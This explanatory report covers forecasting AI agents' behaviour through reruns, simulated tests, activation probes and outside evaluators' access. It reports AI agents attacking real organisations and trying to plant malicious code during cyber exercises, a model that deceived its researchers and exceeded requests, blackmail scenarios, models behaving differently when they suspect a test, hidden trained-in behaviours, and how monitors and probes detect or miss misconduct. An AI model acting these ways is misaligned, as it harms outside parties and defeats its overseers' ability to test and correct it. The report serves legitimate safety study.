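The formulas assume that every rerun starts where the original run did, but investigators often restart from a later point to learn how likely a particular step was. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic cut the transcripts at chosen points and let the models continue, with another Claude model simulating the tool results when a rerun lasted several turns.

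In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as a real company and stopped. Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Anyone who had treated the original transcript as typical would therefore have greatly overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

The 5.5% applies only to the next ten actions. If the model had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every block of ten, it would stop within 100 actions in about 43% of runs. The figure would stay at 5.5% if every run that got past the first ten actions kept going. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

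Small edits had very large effects. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or when its reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated. It always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real. In another incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, a reminder of the task's limits stopped 90% of reruns when it was the last thing in the context and 40% when it came three turns earlier. A copy with a slightly different context may therefore give a very different estimate of p.

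Anthropic notes that repeated draws from the same actions are highly correlated, so extra ones barely improve the precision of its averages. Running a thousand continuations from one point gives an accurate estimate of p at that point, but learning how the agent behaves in general requires many different starting points.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet during a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that this happened in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, which used several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). In the worst case, according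 to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from just before the attack. The replay was not exact, because they replaced the long transcript with a summary, as agent software does when a context fills up, and a simulator with no internet access made up the tool results from information in the original transcripts. They then added information to the summary suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. After each set of edits, they either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the target.

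The edits changed Mythos 5's answers about attacking but didn't stop it from attacking. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every rerun. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack brought the attack rate down to 3 in 25.

Asking an agent what it thinks of an act is a poor substitute for running the agent, even though a question takes far less compute than 50 turns. The question changes the input, so the model may respond to it differently than to the task. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only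 three models.

These replays show what Mythos 5 does once it is about to attack, which says little about how often it gets that far. To measure the behaviour more widely, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting from a summary of failed attempts. Anthropic, in its September assessment, built a simulation of its own to reproduce the same kinds of conduct. The results for the models in both were:

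| Model | AISI: attempted to deliver an attack on an outside party | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

AISI's figures cover only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic's also include acts such as faking an identity or deceiving someone. Anthropic adds that its rates are probably too high, because the model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 was the worst of the four in both simulations, and that conclusion looks reliable. The rates themselves are much less reliable as forecasts. An operator would make very different decisions about Opus 5 at a rate of 1% than at 31%.

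The obstacles in a simulation also affect how often a model attempts an attack. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back in AISI's challenges, their reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, while other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver an attack, but it might have done so in a simulation with fewer barriers.

### When the copy notices the simulation

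A copied agent may notice signs in its input that its environment is simulated, which the original would not see. This can bias a forecast in either direction. The copy may do things it would not do in deployment if it concludes that nothing around it is real, or behave better than it otherwise would if it concludes that someone is testing its alignment.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in the models' chains of thought. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model did so in less than 10%. GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver an attack in 32% of runs, but its doubts about the environment make that number hard to interpret, so the researchers left the model out of the incident replay.

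Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models mentioned it much more often and attacked much less. The researchers cannot tell whether those models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. A forecaster needs to know which, because only better behaviour would carry over to deployment.

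Bad behaviour in a test is relevant to deployment even when the agent has noticed the simulation, because agents can also convince themselves that the real world is a test. During the incident that Anthropic examined most closely, Mythos 5 was on the real internet but mostly described it as simulated. Its reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of actions. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of them to be from real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the agent thought it was being tested.

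### Tests before release

Developers also forecast by simulation when they test a model before release. They run it in artificial situations and use the results to predict how millions of later runs will go.

OpenAI acted on such a forecast in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the model also failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Because OpenAI did not release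 the model, nobody will find out how accurately its tests predicted the model's behaviour in public use.

Anthropic writes that its audits before the release of Mythos 5 did not reveal misalignment as severe as the later incidents did. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. The runs in the incidents were also long, each involving about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

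Time had also been a problem with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave the model a new 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. One response is to make the test resemble the deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a model's use inside an AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research.

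Choosing the right situation can matter far more than the number of runs. Anthropic found its first three incidents, spanning six runs, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. At that rate, a tester who picked runs at random would need about 16,000 of them for an even chance of seeing one like these. On AISI's challenge, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of runs, ten runs would have given a tester a 90% chance of seeing it.

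## Who can read a model's activations

Everyone who ran the tests described so far could give a model an input and watch what it did. Reading its activations takes more access because they exist only in the memory of the machine running the model. The serving software normally discards them during the run. A predictor must control that machine, get help from whoever does, or recompute the activations by running a copy of the weights on the same input.

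The table shows what access each party usually has. "Full input" means everything in the agent's context, including hidden instructions, stored notes and tool results.

| Party | Holds the weights | Sees live activations | Knows the full input | Can run copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated monitor run by the developer | No | If the developer connects it | Whatever the developer passes on | No |
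| Cloud host | Stores them | Unless encryption or a contract prevents it | It passes through the host's machines | Within the same limits |
| Business customer using an interface | No | No | Most of it | Through the interface |
| Outside evaluator | Seldom | Seldom | In its own tests | Through the interface |
| Regulator | No | Only if the developer provides them | Only if the developer provides it | Only if the developer provides access |
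| Anyone who downloads open weights | Yes | Only in their own copies | No | Yes |

Running part of a deployed agent's model requires both the weights and the full input. Only the developer and companies that serve an open model themselves routinely have both.

### Activations described in words

Developers can do more with this access than train a classifier. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they work. Two language models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector h and writes a passage z about it. The reconstructor reads only the passage and tries to reproduce the vector. Training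 reduces the average squared error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser therefore earns a higher reward for passages that preserve more of the information in h. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A reading of this kind can reveal what a model is about to do. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common endings under it were "mouse" and "house".

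During the audit, the tool helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the other language well before the model wrote in it. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, and the researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The model switched languages in all five conversations, so they don't show how often the explanations would mention another language when no switch followed.

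Much of the audit concerned what the model believed about its situation. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about being tested, but the explanations described a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such suspicions, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the 50 explanations showed awareness. This method flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked the measure by making test scenarios more realistic. Measured awareness fell, as they had expected.

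The explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on broad themes, especially those that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and check their findings with other methods.

The autoencoder also uses far more compute than a probe, because the verbaliser is as large as the model it describes. At 200 tokens per explanation, 50 explanations would take 10,000 generated tokens, more than six times the 1,500 in the earlier full-run example. An operator who only wants to know what the model will choose would do better to run the model. The autoencoder is more useful for finding out why the model made its choice, or for noticing something nobody thought to train a probe for.

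### Probes in live services

Developers use probes where they need to check every request. Three companies have published figures for probes that they run in live services or have built for them:

| Developer and model | What the probe detects | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | Less than 1/10,000 of the cost of a language-model classifier |
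| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Would have refused 0.05% of traffic, using a second classifier for suspicious cases | About 1% more compute |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Cyber misuse by the user or the agent | Detected 93.1% of harmful passages | 0.6% lower throughput, with one additional GPU |

The Google figures come from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which reports that its findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The figures are for a research probe, and the deployed probes may perform differently. The research probe's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of input. It missed 26% of attacks that emerged gradually over several messages and 42% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story. A simpler linear probe, which averaged its scores over all the tokens,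 missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts because the harmless text diluted the signal.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million prompts the research probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Google's researchers lowered the error rate by passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model.

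Anthropic's system works the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. A linear probe read activations while the model was writing and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores and would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the cases the probe sent on. People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

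The 1% in the table comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which estimates how much compute the whole system would add if applied to the larger Claude Opus 4. The separate classifier uses almost all of that compute, because the probe adds very little.

Anthropic has since also used probes to monitor cybersecurity work. The probes cover three categories of use, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

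The Reflection AI figures come from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. At the same setting, a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large language model that read only the text, detected 72.7% of harmful passages. Language models labeled both the training and test data, so the 93.1% measures agreement with an automated judge. When the researchers replayed attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response.

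### Detecting harm is different from forecasting a choice

These systems detect whether a request or response is harmful, but none of them predicts an arbitrary future choice. Their designers took steps to stop them from raising an alarm too early.

Cunningham and colleagues consider two conversations with the same harmless beginning, of which only one later turns harmful. If training gave every token the label of its whole conversation, the probe would learn to score the shared beginning at about 0.5. This is exactly what a forecaster would want, since half of the conversations that begin this way end in harm. For a filter it is a mistake, because nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore gave each token t the weight

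w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over the most recent tokens, and τ is a constant, here 1. A token with a score of 5 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can score the harmless beginning low at almost no penalty, provided that it scores the harmful part high.

Alfano and colleagues did something similar by labelling each request, action or explanation in a conversation separately. If a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses, their probe's score should rise during the request and fall during the refusal. The probe comes closest to forecasting when a harmful tool call and the reasoning that leads to it are labelled as one passage, because an alarm during the reasoning then counts as correct even though the agent has not made the call yet.

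A developer could use the same equipment to forecast choices by training the probe on different labels, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did with tool calls. The production systems show that reading activations live works at scale and adds little overhead, but their detection rates are no guide to how accurate such a forecast would be.

### What an automated monitor can do

A monitor can check only the traffic that the developer connects to it. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which the company disclosed in a risk report in August.

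An agent's monitor often doesn't need to forecast the agent's choice, because it can block a tool call after the agent writes it and before other software runs it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for models that try to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. An early forecast matters more when an operator wants to save the compute for the rest of the run, or when someone must act on the choice before the agent makes it, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does.

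Developers may also want to use a probe's score as a training signal, but this can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to change its activations without changing its behaviour.

### Cloud hosts and business customers

Many developers run their models on rented machines. The machines' owner stores the weights and processes every input on its hardware, so it could read the activations. A contract may forbid this, and some chips can hide data from the owner by encrypting it during processing. A cloud company that serves an open model under its own name has no such limits. It controls the serving software and can attach a probe to it.

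Khatri's software is for people in this position. It runs probes that users have trained themselves, either inline or asynchronously. An inline probe works in step with the model and can stop it mid-response, while an asynchronous probe runs separately from generation.

A business that builds an agent on a commercial model can usually only send the model text and receive text back, sometimes with the probabilities of individual tokens. It cannot access the model's weights or activations. However, it knows more than most other parties about the agent's circumstances, because it wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), chose the tools and stored the agent's notes. It may not know what instructions the model's developer adds, and it may see only a summary of the chain of thought.

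Such a customer can still make useful forecasts by sending the same input many times to estimate how often the agent makes each choice, or by training a text classifier on its own records of what the agent did. In the earlier comparisons, text classifiers predicted some choices almost as well as probes did and others far less well. The customer cannot measure this gap for its own classifier without comparing it with a probe.

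### What outside evaluators have received

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside evaluators need to see inside models. At the time, most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators still often had limited access, information and time.

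Access to the chain of thought has changed most. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists access through an interface to the final model, to a "railfree" version and to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, but METR does not list access to activations or weights.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* again mentions raw chains of thought, and also non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Evaluators had not received such wide access before, but any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

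The raw chain of thought is enough for some forecasts, such as DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science questions. On easier questions, a probe can predict the answer earlier than a reader of the text can, and an evaluator without activations would lose that advantage. The evaluator would also miss anything the model never writes down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model stated.

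Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators should receive activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests. It also wants evaluators to be able to steer models and edit their reasoning. In a joint project with OpenAI, it removed passages about whether the model was being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer could not have run this experiment. Apollo Research stands to gain the access it recommends, but the experiment supports its argument that behaviour in a test can give a misleading forecast.

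The UK AI Security Institute has mostly published tests of behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues tested four models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that, in the July 2026 cybersecurity challenge, the institute could also run seven models with their filters against cyber misuse turned off. This is more than a customer can do, but it does not involve reading activations.

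Developers can also withdraw such access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave no public explanation. The institute had tested Mythos Preview that April and found it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

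### Who decides what evaluators can publish

An evaluator's forecast is less useful to the public if the developer controls its publication. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to concern confidential information and reports that the review changed no conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

Anthropic's agreements with METR varied over the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers expected future reviews to have different terms because the company had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

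METR had much more information for two studies it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for them.

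These studies were about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so they mainly required access to company data. Outside researchers forecasting a model's choices could face the same restriction. For example, a developer might let an evaluator train a probe and publish its AUROC, but not the layer, the prompts or the probe itself.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Developers can meet the Act's requirements by other means.

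The code is more generous to a developer's own evaluators than to outside ones. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under Appendix 3.4 includes, "as appropriate", activations, chains of thought, gradients (which measure how an output would respond to small changes inside the model) and the scores for each possible next token. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. A developer could therefore decide that access through an interface is appropriate.

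Appendix 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who follow the code to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article of the same name, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

From August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can request information, request access to models and recall models, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On paper, this gives the Commission a stronger position than the UK institute, which depends on developers' consent. But to forecast what a particular agent would do, the Commission would also need the agent's full input, which may be on a business customer's servers rather than the developer's.

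Apollo Research describes evaluators' access in the United States as voluntary. It says unreliable evaluations could undermine the aims of California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. It recommends that the government set standards for access when buying AI for high-stakes uses, and that outside evaluators receive the same kinds of access a developer's own evaluators used.

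Developers have reason to be careful because people who can inspect a model closely may leak or steal valuable information about it. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, held workshops that matched types of access to closed models with the risks they create and possible safeguards. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments in which evaluators could work without taking data away. This would suit probes well, because an evaluator could train one inside the environment and take out only the accuracy figures.

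### Open weights

Anyone can read the activations of a model whose weights are public. Two companies released the weights of large models late in 2026. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon released Ergo on December 1 (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*).

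Even with permission, hardware may be an obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them requires 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before the model processes any text. Smaller models such as Qwen3-4B fit on a single ordinary graphics card, which helps explain why so many of the experiments on predicting choices used them.

Independent research is easier with open models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for popular open models and the code to make more, so people outside Anthropic can also read descriptions of activations.

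However, these are not the models people most want to forecast. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights are private. A probe trained on one model won't necessarily work on another, because the same direction in their activations may not mean the same thing. An outsider who studies Ergo may learn which kinds of choice tend to be readable early, but would still need Opus 5.5's activations to forecast its choices with a probe.

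### What the weights leave out

Suppose a company builds an agent on an open model, and someone else downloads the same model to predict what the agent will choose. Both start with the same weights, but the agent's choice also depends on things the download doesn't include.

The system prompt is often the most important thing for a forecaster to know, and in the blackmail scenario it is more informative than the weights. Gemma's blackmail rate ranged from 0% to 61% across six versions of the prompt, with the weights unchanged. If all six are equally likely and the forecaster doesn't know which one the agent has, the best strategy is to predict no blackmail every time, which is right in 82.5% of runs but misses every blackmail run. A forecaster who knows the prompt should predict blackmail on the permissive version and no blackmail on the others. This is right in 86% of runs, catches 58% of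 the blackmail runs, and gives a false alarm in 8% of the rest.

An agent's software may also add notes from earlier sessions to the context as memory. Two agents with the same weights and system prompt can therefore behave differently because they have done different work. The position of a note can also affect their behavior, as the position of the reminder did in Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5.

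The company may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of its own. The weights then differ from the public ones. A common method called LoRA leaves each large matrix W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the thin matrices A and B share a dimension of 16, then A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W. The company can keep them in a small private file. A probe trained on the public model may be inaccurate on the fine-tuned one, and an outsider has no runs of the fine-tuned model to check it against.

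Lastly, the download does not contain the agent's random draws. Even if a forecaster obtained the prompt, the memory and the fine-tuned weights, sampling would still limit the accuracy of any forecast made at the end of the prompt.

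## AI systems predicting other AI systems

An AI agent needs the same access as a person to predict another agent's choice. It can write code and run experiments quickly, but it can see another model's activations only if it controls the machine running that model or has a tool that displays them. Most agents cannot read their own activations either, because the activations don't appear in the text the model reads.

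What an agent can do depends on which system it has to predict:

| System to predict | Weights | Full input | Ways to predict its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger met through text | No | No | Read its messages and ask it questions |
| A copy of the agent itself | Rarely | Only the parts both copies share | Predict its own choice and assume the copy's will match |
| A known open-weight model | Yes, with permission and hardware | Seldom | Run it, fully or partly |
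| A model under audit | Through the developer's tools | Yes, in the auditor's own tests | Whatever the tools allow |

### An auditor with interpretability tools

Researchers already use AI agents to look for unwanted behaviour in other models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools that read or change activations help such an agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using different combinations of training methods. They fine-tuned each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour when asked.

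The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In some runs it also had a tool that used the model's activations:

| Tool | What the auditor saw |
|---|---|
| Steering vectors, in two versions | The model's normal answer beside a steered one |
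| Sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many separate features | The strongest features at each token |
| Logit lens | Next-token guesses decoded from a middle layer |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions of activations in words, much like those from natural language autoencoders |

Except for steering, these tools showed results from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The auditor never handled the raw activations and could not use any of the tools to train a probe.

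With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool had another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text instead of chat, and gave the auditor all the results. It did not use activations. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Activation tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Average success barely changed on models that had learned from example conversations.

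Running the target on many inputs therefore helped this auditor more than reading the target's activations did, partly because of the auditor's limitations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without improving the final guesses, because the auditor sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate the signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger model might do better with the same tools. The task also differs from forecasting a single choice, since the auditor had to work out what kind of behaviour to look for before predicting when it would appear.

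### Models predicting their own behaviour

A model might also predict its own behavior. A probe can detect only what its training labels cover, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to report what the objective is, which requires no access to activations. Such reports are more useful if a model has information about itself that outsiders lack.

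Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They gave a model a prompt and recorded a property of its answer, such as the second character, whether a number was even, or whether the model had chosen the option that made more money. They then fine-tuned the model to predict that property when asked a question that began "Suppose you were asked the following" and included the prompt. The model had to answer without a chain of thought.

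Training used 30,000 examples from six datasets, and testing used six others. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%.

The researchers then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. In every pairing, the second model predicted the first model less accurately than the first model predicted itself, which suggests that self-prediction relies on more than patterns in the examples. GPT-4o is generally more capable than Llama, but its accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour was 17 percentage points lower than Llama's own.

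Another experiment changed a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a different model's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. The model's predictions about itself followed its new behaviour, which would be unlikely if it had only memorised facts about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out what it would answer and then the property of that answer. This would resemble a partial run, because the question contains the whole hypothetical prompt and the model processes it with the same weights that would produce the real answer. The second model uses different weights. The experiments did not test this mechanism.

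Self-prediction is a weak forecasting method. Its accuracy of 49% is far below what running the model on the prompt would achieve, especially since the researchers generated the correct answers at temperature 0. The models also struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

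### What a probe finds and what the model reports

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) compared a probe with a model's own report on the same question. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a vector to its activations at every word of one sentence, leaving the text unchanged. The model then had to name that sentence, and a linear probe predicted it from the activation at the position just before the model's answer. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

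OLMo's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could see when each ability appeared:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 37.2% | Not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was in the activations long before the model could report it. Some of it was there before any training, because even a network with random weights passes on traces of a large disturbance. A correct report therefore shows that the model can use a signal that a simple classifier also finds easily, not that it has a general ability to inspect its own computation.

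The accuracy of the reports also depended heavily on the set-up. The 89.6% accuracy came from adding the vector at the first layer, which the researchers chose because the released model did best there. At layer 6, with the same relative strength, the model was right only 37.7% of the time. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials and the model had no examples.

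Other studies that Rubin and colleagues review support the same conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. Hahami and colleagues found that disturbances could make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so a correct "yes" is weak evidence that the model noticed the disturbance. These studies don't address a model's future choices, but they suggest that an agent with access to another model's activations should train a probe before relying on what the model reports about itself.

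### When paying to simulate is worthwhile

An agent that can run another one still has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split, but Bobble may have instructed it to take everything. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation first, and then trust it only if it cooperates.

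The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| Alice's action | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Alice's expected payoffs are

trust: 25(1 − d) − 100d

simulate: 25(1 − d) − 7

walk out: 0

Simulating beats trusting when 100d > 7, so d must be above 7%. It beats walking out when 25(1 − d) > 7, so d must be below 72%. Between those limits, the simulation is worth buying because it could change what Alice does. It is worth most when d is 20%, where trusting and walking out both have an expected payoff of zero and simulating has an expected payoff of $13,000. If the simulation cost more than $20,000, it would not be worth buying at any value of d.

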